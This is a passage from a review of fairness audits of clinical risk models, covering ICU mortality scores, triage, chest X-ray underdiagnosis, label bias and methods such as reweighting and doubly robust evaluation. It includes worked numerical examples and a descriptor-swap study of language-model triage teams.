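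### An audit with stated flagging rules

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, October 2026) includes a subgroup audit of a model that uses data from the first six hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital within 30 days. The researchers trained the model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on 9,806 patients not used in training, of whom 1,042 died. Its AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.731 for SOFA.

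They compared 18 groups defined by race, sex, age and type of intensive care unit. They flagged a group if its AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall value, or if its average predicted risk differed from its observed death rate by more than two percentage points. The table lists the five flagged groups and two unflagged ones. The difference is predicted minus observed, so a positive number means the model overpredicted deaths, whereas a positive calibration intercept means it underpredicted them.

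| | Patients | Died | AUROC | Predicted minus observed | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.853 | −0.3 points | Ranking |
| Mixed medical and surgical unit | 1,559 | 12.4% | 0.857 | −0.5 points | Ranking |
| Black | 895 | 7.7% | 0.906 | +2.4 points | Calibration |
| Other or unknown race | 1,826 | 16.7% | 0.914 | −3.0 points | Calibration |
| Other types of unit | 819 | 2.4% | 0.911 | +2.2 points | Calibration |
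| Medical unit | 1,862 | 16.7% | 0.867 | −0.7 points | None |
| Asian | 272 | 12.1% | 0.881 | −1.8 points | None |

Stated rules let readers check every decision, but fixed limits are crude. The medical unit was not flagged because its AUROC was 0.8673, just above the limit of 0.8669. Only about 33 Asian patients died, so chance alone could shift their calibration result by about four points either way, and the lack of a flag is weak evidence of how well the model works for them. A gap of two points also matters more when deaths are rare. In the "other types of unit" group, the model predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred.

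Chance is a less likely explanation for the overprediction in Black patients. A rough 95% interval, allowing only for chance in the number of deaths, runs from 0.7 to 4.2 points. But Ismukhamedova and colleagues made 36 checks without correcting for multiple testing, and they call the results exploratory. They recommend recalibrating the model for both flagged racial groups before anyone uses it. Their audit covered only the Boston patients and did not include insurance or language. They also tested the model on three outside databases. In eICU, where they could reconstruct only 18% of the inputs, AUROC fell to 0.727.

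### Which gaps recur

The age gap is the most consistent. SOFA, SOFA-2, APACHE IVa and the 2026 model all ranked older patients by risk less accurately than younger ones, at hospitals in several parts of the country. Underpredicting older patients' deaths is easier to avoid. Age was the most influential input in the 2026 model, and the model's predictions for patients over 80 were only 0.3 points too low on average. But its AUROC fell from 0.955 at ages 18 to 49 to 0.853 at 80 and over, so including age corrected the average predicted risk without making older patients as easy to rank.

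Models also overpredicted deaths among Black patients in eICU, in the older Boston data, and in Chicago and St Louis, as did the 2026 model. SOFA-2 was the exception, but its result is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because the 2026 model overpredicted at the same hospital. Both 2026 Boston studies also found that deaths were underpredicted among patients whose race was unknown, though the audit grouped them with patients of "other" race.

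Racial gaps in ranking or in missed deaths depend much more on the model and the dataset. The benchmark model that Röösli and colleagues tested ranked Black patients by risk less accurately than white patients in every test, while the severity scores ranked both groups about equally well. At the Philadelphia children's hospital, P-WIN missed more events in Black children, but there were too few events to be sure of the difference. In Al Noman and colleagues' test, sensitivity varied widely even among Black women with different insurance, but this result also rests on very few deaths. Overprediction tends to reduce the number of missed deaths. It harms patients in triage, where they can be denied a ventilator because their predicted risk is high, but in an alert system it mainly causes false alarms.

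Results by insurance are the least stable, and age probably explains much of the gap for Medicare. Suppose a score that ignores age gives 2,000 patients the same predicted risk of 7.75%. Half have private insurance and half have Medicare, and the true risk is 5% under 65 and 10% from 65 on, whatever the insurance:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
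| Private insurance | 800 | 200 | 77.5 | 60 |
| Medicare | 100 | 900 | 77.5 | 95 |

The score overpredicts deaths for privately insured patients and underpredicts them for Medicare patients, although insurance itself does not affect risk. SOFA-2 shows the same pattern. Its AUROC is 0.73 for Medicare patients, between the values for ages 65 to 74 (0.75) and 75 and over (0.72). Ellen and colleagues think age is the likely cause, and Röösli and colleagues also link the severe underprediction they found for Medicare patients to the patients' older age. Comparing insurance types within each age band would test this, but Ellen and colleagues did not report this comparison.

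Age is a less plausible explanation for the Medicaid results, since most adults whose main insurance is Medicaid are under 65. SOFA-2 ranked Medicaid patients by risk as accurately as it ranked privately insured patients, while the benchmark model ranked them less accurately in two of its three tests.

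## Differences found in other clinical models

Outside intensive care, several models miss more cases among Black, younger or poorer patients. In intensive care, by contrast, most severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black patients. The gaps outside intensive care also vary by model, and researchers disagree about how much of them comes from the models and how much from differences between the patients.

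### Hospital wards

Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, tested a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying within six months. The model is meant to prompt a consultation about palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and help seriously ill people plan their treatment. The test covered 58,464 stays by 41,327 adults at three city hospitals in 2017.

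The model missed a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among non-Hispanic white patients, by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 7.8). Its false-alarm rate was also 6.0 points lower for Black patients and its accuracy 5.1 points higher, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have thought the model worked better for them. The pattern was similar for Hispanic patients, younger patients, those with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and those from poorer neighbourhoods.

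AUROC and calibration showed no consistent differences between groups. Teeple and colleagues suspect that age contributes to the gap, because it had the second-largest effect in the model and Black patients were younger on average. A model can miss a larger share of deaths in a younger group even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose high-risk patients have a 50% risk of death, low-risk patients have a 10% risk, and the model flags everyone above 30%. In an older group of 1,000 with 200 high-risk patients, the model flags 100 of 180 deaths, or 56%. In a younger group of 1,000 with 100 high-risk patients, it flags 50 of 140 deaths, or 36%. The false-positive rate is also lower in the younger group, at 6% against 12%.

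*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* reports nearly the opposite pattern by race for its model of emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Sensitivity was highest for African American patients on both outcomes, and lowest for Hispanic patients and those of "other" race on emergency visits. Sensitivity was also higher for patients from the quarter of neighbourhoods that scored lowest on an index of local conditions, although AUROC hardly differed between neighbourhoods. If emergency visits are more common in those neighbourhoods, more patients there would have predicted risks above the threshold, which would explain the higher sensitivity.

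### Kidney transplants and emergency triage

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested three models separately for different patient groups. One model sorts patients arriving by ambulance at a German emergency department into four levels of urgency: red (most urgent), orange, yellow and green. It combines a language-processing program with expert-written rules to catch more of the most urgent cases. The table gives results for red and orange. Its counts of flagged red cases are calculated from the published rates.

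| | Cases | Red cases flagged | Sensitivity, red | Sensitivity, orange | Positive predictive value, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 9,001 | 107 of 124 | 86% | 53% | 21% |
| Under 18 | 958 | 14 of 18 | 78% | 40% | 30% |
| Over 85 | 1,806 | 14 of 16 | 88% | 44% | 16% |
| Men | 4,348 | 67 of 77 | 87% | 57% | 27% |
| Women | 4,634 | 39 of 46 | 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Age not recorded | 91 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 45% | 36% |

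The clearest gap is in orange cases among children. The model identified 40% of these, compared with about 55% of orange cases in everyone else (rough interval for the difference, 6 to 24 points). Sensitivity for orange cases was also 8 points lower in women than in men (interval about 1 to 15 points), although Roller and colleagues call the results for men and women roughly similar.

Other differences in the table are weaker evidence of a fault. Positive predictive value for red cases was much lower in women than in men, but the false-positive rate was a little over 4% in both, and red cases were about half as common in women. The researchers also report a strong drop in performance for patients over 85. Positive predictive value fell for red cases and sensitivity fell for orange ones, but the model found red cases in this group as often as in others.

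Performance was worse at every level of urgency for patients with no recorded age. These patients made up 1% of cases, but 6.6% of them were red, compared with 1.4% of all cases, perhaps because ambulance crews write down less when a patient is critically ill. A model that depends on complete records may therefore do worst for the patients who need help fastest. Without the expert rules, the language-processing program found 2 of the 6 red cases and 1 of the 11 orange cases in this group. With the rules, it found 4 and 5, but there were so few cases that its true sensitivity for red could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

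All these results depend on triage labels, and a manual check found that about 30% of the labels were wrong. Some predictions counted as misses may therefore have been correct.

The second model predicts, at each visit, whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days. Its AUROC was 0.94 for women and 0.95 for men, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.49 for women and 0.61 for men. That area was also smaller for kidneys from deceased donors (0.53) than for those from living donors (0.70). Women and recipients of deceased donors' kidneys had slightly higher event rates, which should have made their areas larger, so event rates cannot explain these gaps.

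Roller and colleagues suggest that the model learned from more men than women, and that creatinine is a less reliable sign of kidney function in frail patients with little muscle. However, the 16,520 predictions for women came from only 114 patients, each scored many times, so a few women whose transplants failed could account for much of the gap.

The third model predicts death in intensive care using MIMIC-III, the database also used for the mortality benchmark. It too ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.89. Its patients overlap with the benchmark's, so the result is not independent confirmation. The test also included only 24 deaths among Black patients.

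### Chest X-rays and the dispute over missed disease

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) started much of the debate about imaging models. The researchers trained models on public chest X-ray collections from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, Stanford, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. Each model estimated the chance of several diseases and of "no finding", meaning none of them. They then measured how often a model predicted "no finding" for an image labelled with a disease, using the same threshold for all patients.

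In the Boston data, models missed disease most often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. They missed it even more often in some combinations of these groups. For example, they missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates of missed disease in the Stanford and combined data, but in the NIH data the rates were highest in men and patients over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, and its results for patients over 80 are based on few images.

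The groups with higher rates of missed disease had lower rates of false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would raise both rates, so the models must be selectively labelling under-served patients as healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. The model tends to predict a higher chance of "no finding" in a group with more healthy patients, so more images pass the shared threshold, including some that show disease. The palliative care model's lower predicted risks for younger patients could have had the same effect.

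Their other objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. When compared with radiologists' readings, the software's "no finding" label scored as low as 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Doctors may also have missed disease more often in some groups. The same mistakes would then appear in the training and test data, so a model would be marked right for repeating them and wrong for detecting the missed disease. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also objected that the study had not ruled out other differences between the groups.

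Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that missing disease more often in one group harms its patients, even if the gap arises because disease is more common in some groups than others. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences for patients could be equally bad whatever the cause, but say the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for a difference in prevalence by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data, but to correct wrong labels, someone has to read the images again.

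Later studies give the threshold explanation some support. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease prevalence, which reduced some of the differences in error rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared groups within one hospital, X-ray view and age band, and traced the differences to the shared threshold.

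A model that detects blocked airways from chest X-rays shows a similar pattern. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for white patients, but specificity was 14 points higher. Sensitivity was 46 points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74. Blocked airways were less common in both Asian and younger patients. The condition is defined by a breathing test, so mistakes in reading X-rays are unlikely to explain these differences.

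There is less evidence on whether label errors contribute to the gaps. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about Stanford images at similar rates across groups, and concluded that label errors are probably not a major cause. This doesn't rule them out, because radiologists can agree on a wrong label.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, provide the strongest evidence that the models themselves contribute to performance gaps between groups. They tested a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels. On 666 Stanford images, it detected three conditions about as well as radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the rate of missed disease differed much more between groups for the model than for three radiologists reading the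 same images. If the model's gaps arose only because one group's images were harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar gaps.

The threshold explanation remains possible because the model used one threshold for everyone. The study's p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are implausibly small for 666 images and probably come from testing repeated samples of the same patients. In a Spanish collection, the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings. For one finding with 163 images, the gap was 100 points, which suggests that some groups had very few cases.

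Using the model's internal data, the researchers could also identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists did barely better than guessing. This shows that the model has information related to race, but it does not show that the model uses this information to detect disease, a distinction Glocker and colleagues also draw.

The gap between men and women also varies between studies. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested one model on three image collections and found better performance for men in all three. One of these was the NIH collection, where the 2021 models had missed disease more often in men.

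### Studies that found little difference

Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, built a model from the records of 6,940 adults in one US health system. It predicts whether a patient will have heart disease, stroke and related conditions, or heart failure within three years, as 29.6% of these patients did. Unlike the PREVENT equations, it uses race as an input.

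AUROC was 0.71 for Black patients and 0.69 for white patients. A rough interval for the difference runs from 0.01 in favour of white patients to 0.05 in favour of Black patients, so the model is unlikely to be much worse at ranking Black patients by risk. Harris and colleagues also report that observed and predicted numbers of events matched for Black, white, male and female patients. This is weak evidence because they made the comparison on the patients they had used to build the model, where ordinary logistic regression forces the two totals to match in any group with its own yes-or-no input, such as women or Black patients.

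The model had no such input for people who used both drugs, and they had 21% more events than predicted. The group included only 261 people, so chance could explain the difference.

Patient selection could also distort the results. Harris and colleagues kept patients who had an event within three years or a visit after that time, and excluded those who left the health system without an event. This probably raises the event rate, most of all in groups whose patients leave more often.

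*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared screening that used AI with screening by human readers in 29 groups of women or types of screening. It found no notable differences among 45,602 women, but 25 of the 29 groups had fewer than 300 cancers. Among the 83 cancers in women of unspecified ethnicity, sensitivity was 6.0 points lower with AI, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher. The study compared AI with human readers within each group, so it does not establish that AI performed equally well across groups.

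### Changing only the recorded race

All these studies compare different patients, who may differ in age, illness and many other ways. Another kind of test uses the same patients but changes the information about their race that the model receives.

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two models on emergency visits to the Boston hospital whose patients Movva and colleagues also studied. Only one used race as an input, and both had an AUROC of 0.84. Adding race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for white patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. These changes nearly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the race labels in data with equal numbers of patients from each group.

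The changes are consistent with the hospital's past admission rates, which were 43% for white patients, 29% for Black patients and 25% for Hispanic patients. The test cannot show whether the lower predictions are more accurate about who needed a bed or reproduce unequal care.

A descriptor-swap test changes the patient's description but keeps the model the same. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used this method in *Disparity Laundering* to test teams of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. They wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency cases from the Boston hospital, each in versions that differed only in a word for race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which first answered separately, then saw some of each other's answers over two rounds. A final step then combined their answers into a triage level from 1 (most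 urgent) to 5. Pairing five models with four ways of sharing answers gave 20 teams, and each team went through the cases three times.

In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black versions received more urgent triage levels on average than the white versions, and in the other three there was no difference. The Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent levels than the white versions in nearly all teams.

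The differences were small, averaging 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. In the team with the largest gap, the Black version received a more urgent level in 35 of about 360 comparisons and the white version in 10. All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they provide much less evidence than 60 separate experiments. The consistent direction of the differences across five models is more convincing than the number of runs.

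Comparing accuracy would have missed this gap. In 60 cases with a reference triage level, the teams were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and this error differed by at most 0.044 levels between the Black and white versions. Many of the levels the models assigned were not urgent enough, so a more urgent answer for a Black patient was sometimes closer to the reference. Wang and colleagues still consider the gap harmful, because giving one group priority for no medical reason takes staff and beds from other patients.

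They also found that deleting race from the last step's input hardly changed the gap, because the earlier answers already reflected race. Testing only one model or one step can therefore miss a difference in the team's final decision. They recommend running the whole system on each version of a case and comparing the results.

Descriptor-swap tests and stratified evaluations detect different problems:

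| Problem | Descriptor swap | Stratified evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to a word for race | Detects it, even with few cases | Detects it only if errors change enough to measure |
| A device gives wrong readings for one group | Misses it | Can detect it, given enough events and correct labels |
| One group's records are less complete | Misses it | Can detect it |
| Groups differ in age or severity | Unaffected, because the patients are the same | Can show a gap that the model did not cause |
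| The recorded outcomes are wrong for one group | Unaffected, because it does not need outcomes | Can show a false gap or hide a real one |

Swapping the descriptor can show that a model's answer depends on it, but not which answer is right. The test also works only if the model receives the descriptor. SOFA does not use race, so it would pass a swap test, although in eICU data it gave Black and white patients with different risks of death the same priority for a ventilator.

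## Why a gap, or the lack of one, can mislead

Even when chance cannot explain a performance gap between groups, the model is only one possible cause, since a faultless model can perform very differently in two groups. A model that serves one group badly can also appear to perform equally well in both.

### Case mix

Imagine a model that is exactly right about everyone. Each patient's true risk of an event is 5%, 20% or 60%, and the model predicts exactly that risk. Two groups of 1,000 patients differ only in how many patients have each risk:

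| True and predicted risk | Group A: patients | Group A: events | Group B: patients | Group B: events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 800 | 160 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 | 225 |

If the model flags patients with a risk above 50%, it flags the 100 highest-risk patients in each group. That catches 60 of 120 events in group A (50%) and 60 of 225 in group B (27%). AUROC is also higher in A (0.78) than in B (0.64), because most of group B's patients have the same risk, so no model could rank them. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and its positive predictive value is 60% in each.

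The direction of the gap depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the same model would catch 80 of 120 events in group A (67%) and 220 of 225 in group B (98%).

Equal sensitivity at the original threshold would require treating similar patients differently. To catch half of group B's events, the model would have to flag about 263 more patients in group B, all with a 20% risk, but not group A patients with the same risk. An evaluator who looked only at sensitivity would then find no gap and might call the model fair.

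Case mix might explain the palliative care model's lower sensitivity for younger patients. It might also explain part of the age gap in how well models rank intensive care patients by risk, if older patients' true risks lie closer together, since similar risks are harder to rank.

### What the best possible model would do

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the best possible model would perform in different groups. This model predicts, for every combination of inputs, the actual share of patients with those inputs who have the event. The paper considers several ways in which groups can differ, and in each case the best model can perform better in some groups than in others.

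Under covariate shift, as in the case-mix example, the groups have different mixes of inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk regardless of group. The best model is calibrated in every group, but its sensitivity and false-positive rate usually differ between groups. Adding group membership as an input would not improve its predictions.

Under label shift, the event is more common in one group, but patients who have it have the same distribution of features in every group, as do patients who don't. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 20% of another, and a blood test is positive in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. A model that flags everyone with a positive test has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups. But the chance that someone with a positive test has the disease is 47% in the first group and 67% in the second.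 If the groups are the same size, a model trained on both that uses only the test result will predict 59% for everyone who tests positive, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

| How the groups differ | Best model that does not use group as an input | What accounts for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibrated in each group, but error rates usually differ | The mix of inputs |
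| Label shift | Equal error rates, but miscalibrated in the groups | The share of patients with the event |
| The same inputs mean a different risk, or the disease shows itself differently | Usually miscalibrated, and error rates usually differ | Neither of these alone |

Adding group as an input makes the best model calibrated in every row of the table, but its error rates are then no longer equal across groups under label shift. This is the same conflict between fairness criteria, and the table shows which criterion to expect in each case. A sensitivity gap is weak evidence of a fault under covariate shift, but under label shift, the same gap in a model that does not use group means that some assumption is wrong.

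### Comparing groups with the same case mix

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to find out how much of a gap comes from case mix. The evaluator chooses what to hold constant, such as the model's inputs, and weights each patient in the whole population by the estimated chance that someone with those inputs belongs to group B. The weighted population then has the same mix of inputs as group B. The evaluator calculates sensitivity, or any other average measure, in the weighted population and subtracts it from group B's result.

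In the case-mix example, the steps give:

| Risk | All patients | Weight (share in group B) | Patients after weighting | Events after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 1/9 | 100 | 5 |
| 20% | 900 | 8/9 | 800 | 160 |
| 60% | 200 | 1/2 | 100 | 60 |

Sensitivity is 35% for all 2,000 patients and 27% in group B, a gap of 8 points. In the weighted population it is 60 of 225, or 27%, the same as in group B, so case mix accounts for the whole gap. If a clear difference remained after weighting, that would mean patients with the same inputs have different outcomes or predictions in different groups.

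The comparison can miss a large problem when a group makes up most of the population it is compared with. Suppose the group B patients whom the model rates at 20% risk really have a 40% risk. Group B then has 385 events and a sensitivity of 16%. But eight of every nine patients rated at 20% come from group B, so sensitivity in the weighted population is also about 16%. Weighting only group A's patients to match group B's mix would give 27% and show a gap of 11 points. But each of group A's 100 patients at that level would then count eight times, so a few more or fewer events among them would change the result a lot. Pfohl and colleagues prefer weighting the whole population because no weight can then exceed 1.

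Pfohl and colleagues point out that a poorly fitted model causes a more serious problem. Suppose a model was trained on few patients at the middle risk level and predicts 5% for them instead of 20%. It predicts 105 events in each group. Group A has 120, so the error is modest, but group B has 225, more than twice as many as predicted. The weighted population also has 225 events and 105 predicted, so comparing it with group B shows no difference. An evaluator would attribute the gap to case mix, although a better model would remove it.

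Another test is whether patients with the same predicted risk have the same event rate in every group. A poorly fitted model can pass this test too. The comparison is also uninformative when the inputs almost reveal a patient's group, because few patients from different groups then have similar inputs.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, with 50,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing in each situation, and the results generally agreed with it. They also used California census records, but no patient data. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in the groups' inputs explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups. These differences explained less of the gap when the model predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved predictions for nearly every group.

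### When the label measures the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. The best-known case where that assumption failed is the extra-care programme that Barocas and colleagues cite. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctor for review. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

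The score was calibrated on its own label, the next year's medical spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and it was also close in the top 5%. Race was not an input. An evaluator who compared predictions with the label would have found almost no difference between the groups.

The researchers then compared the score with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes control, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

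To measure the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model knows in advance, so 46.5% is more than a better label could be expected to achieve. They also trained three models on the same inputs but with different labels:

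| Label | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, while the models' ability to identify costly or ill patients changed much less. Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level.

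The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

The researchers found this fault because they had a second outcome to compare with the score. That outcome, the number of conditions, is also an imperfect measure of health, because a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients' conditions went undiagnosed more often, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

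### When nobody tested the patient

A label can also measure the right thing but miss cases. Many sepsis models take their labels from laboratory results and count patients without a test as not having sepsis. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 true sepsis cases. Staff test everyone with sepsis in group A, but in group B they test only 120 of the 200:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
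| Recorded cases | 200 | 120 |
| Recorded cases the model flagged | 160 | 108 |
| Unrecorded cases the model flagged | – | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 64% |

The model appears to perform better for group B but actually performs worse. This can happen if it relies on the same signs that lead staff to order a test, because it then tends to detect and miss the same cases as they do. The 20 unrecorded cases that it did flag count as false alarms.

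Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied when training on such labels makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately. They found no gap if the groups had the same mix of characteristics and the same risks, because the model then could not tell the groups apart. If one group had higher-risk characteristics, undertesting that group produced a gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group did little harm, with an AUROC gap of at most 0.01 in simulations, because that group had few cases to miss. If the disease presented differently in the two groups, a gap usually appeared unless staff tested the patients in each group who were most likely to have it.

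The simulations assumed accurate tests and a disease that a good model could identify perfectly, so real gaps could differ in size. The models were also scored against the true cases, which hospital evaluators don't have. The researchers recommend finding out which group has the higher risk and whether staff apply a stricter standard before testing that group.

Laboratory testing appears to differ by race, but the differences are small when patients are similar. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and white adults in Boston and Michigan. Each visit by a Black patient was matched with one by a white patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage rating. In Boston, white patients were more likely to have a full blood count, by 9.1 percentage points before matching and 1.7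 points after.

| Test, matched visits in Boston | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture (looks for bacteria in the blood) | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan results were similar. Blood cultures matter most for sepsis labels, and Black patients had about 8% fewer of them. That difference is far smaller than the 40% of cases that go unrecorded in the invented example, but the study could not show how many patients with sepsis went untested. White patients had fewer troponin tests, so labels for heart attacks might miss more cases among them. The study found matches for only about half of the Boston visits by Black patients. Matching on triage rating could also hide a difference in testing if nurses gave Black patients lower priority for the same illness, although the results were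 similar without the rating.

### When treatment prevents the event

A correct prediction can look wrong because staff acted in time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups will go into septic shock unless staff treat them, and a model flags exactly those patients. Treatment prevents shock in half of those who get it, but staff treat more of the flagged patients in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
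|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients treated | 80 | 30 |
| Cases of shock prevented | 40 | 15 |
| Cases of shock recorded | 60 | 85 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 60% | 85% |

The model is perfect in both groups but seems to raise more false alarms in group A because that group got better care. Running a model without showing staff the alerts, as the Philadelphia children's hospital did with P-WIN, removes the influence of the alerts but not the effect of treatment that staff give anyway.

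Treatment can also hide a fault. Suppose 10% of group A and 16% of group B would have the event without treatment, but the care group B already gets lowers its rate to 10%. A model trained on these records would predict 10% for both groups and be perfectly calibrated. If the hospital then used the model to decide who needed that care, group B would seem to need it no more than group A. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) warns that, for this reason, ordinary measures can make a model that discriminates against a group look fair.

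Whether to remove the effect of treatment depends on what the model is for. APACHE IV is used to compare the results of hospitals' care, so its predictions should reflect usual care. A model that helps staff decide whom to treat should predict what would happen without the treatment.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, showed how to test a model against this untreated outcome, which nobody observes for treated patients. Testing only on untreated patients is misleading, because staff tend to treat the sickest and the rest are not typical. Instead, the evaluator builds two extra models. One estimates each patient's risk without treatment, m, from the untreated patients. The other estimates each patient's chance of getting treatment, π. If T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and Y is the recorded outcome, each patient's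 estimated untreated outcome is:

estimate = m + (1 − T)/(1 − π) × (Y − m)

Suppose four similar patients each have an m of 20% and a π of 75%, and three of them get treatment. Each treated patient counts as 0.2. The untreated patient counts as 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 if the event happens and 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6 if it does not. Neither value makes sense as one person's risk, but averages across patients do. If untreated patients like these have the event 40% of the time, the untreated patient counts as 1.0 on average. The average for the four is then (0.6 + 1.0)/4 = 0.4, which is the true untreated risk even though m was wrong. In a large enough sample, the method works if either of the two extra models is correct, so statisticians call it doubly robust. To get sensitivity, the evaluator adds up the estimates for flagged patients and divides by the total for all patients.

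The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, and no one can test this assumption. If a nurse treated a patient because the patient looked grey, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate is biased. The method also needs some patients of every kind to go untreated. In intensive care, nearly everyone in septic shock gets antibiotics, so the records contain little evidence of what would happen without them.

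Coston and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated cases in two groups, one treated 71% of the time and the other 40%. Treatment cut risk by 90%. The recorded event rate was 17%, but it would have been 40% without treatment. A model trained to predict recorded outcomes looked better than one trained to predict untreated risk when both were judged against recorded outcomes, but worse when they were judged against the true untreated outcomes. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the truth.

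They also used more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where the "treatment" was an investigation and the event was another call within six months. When compared with recorded outcomes, the model of risk without an investigation seemed poorly calibrated by race, because Black families were investigated more often and an investigation made another call less likely. The doubly robust estimates showed good calibration for both races. The true outcomes without an investigation are unknown, but other evidence is consistent with those estimates. If each model had selected half of the calls, the model of risk without an investigation would have included 73% of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home, compared with about half for the ordinary model.

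*Prediction under interventions* (2023) extends the idea to treatment that can start at any time during follow-up. Its method stops counting patients once their treatment departs from the plan under study, and gives more weight to those who remain. The software toolkit *FairLogue* (2026) includes a version for groups defined by several attributes. Neher and Wolfson used doubly robust estimates in the unfairness tree.

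### Patients missing from the data

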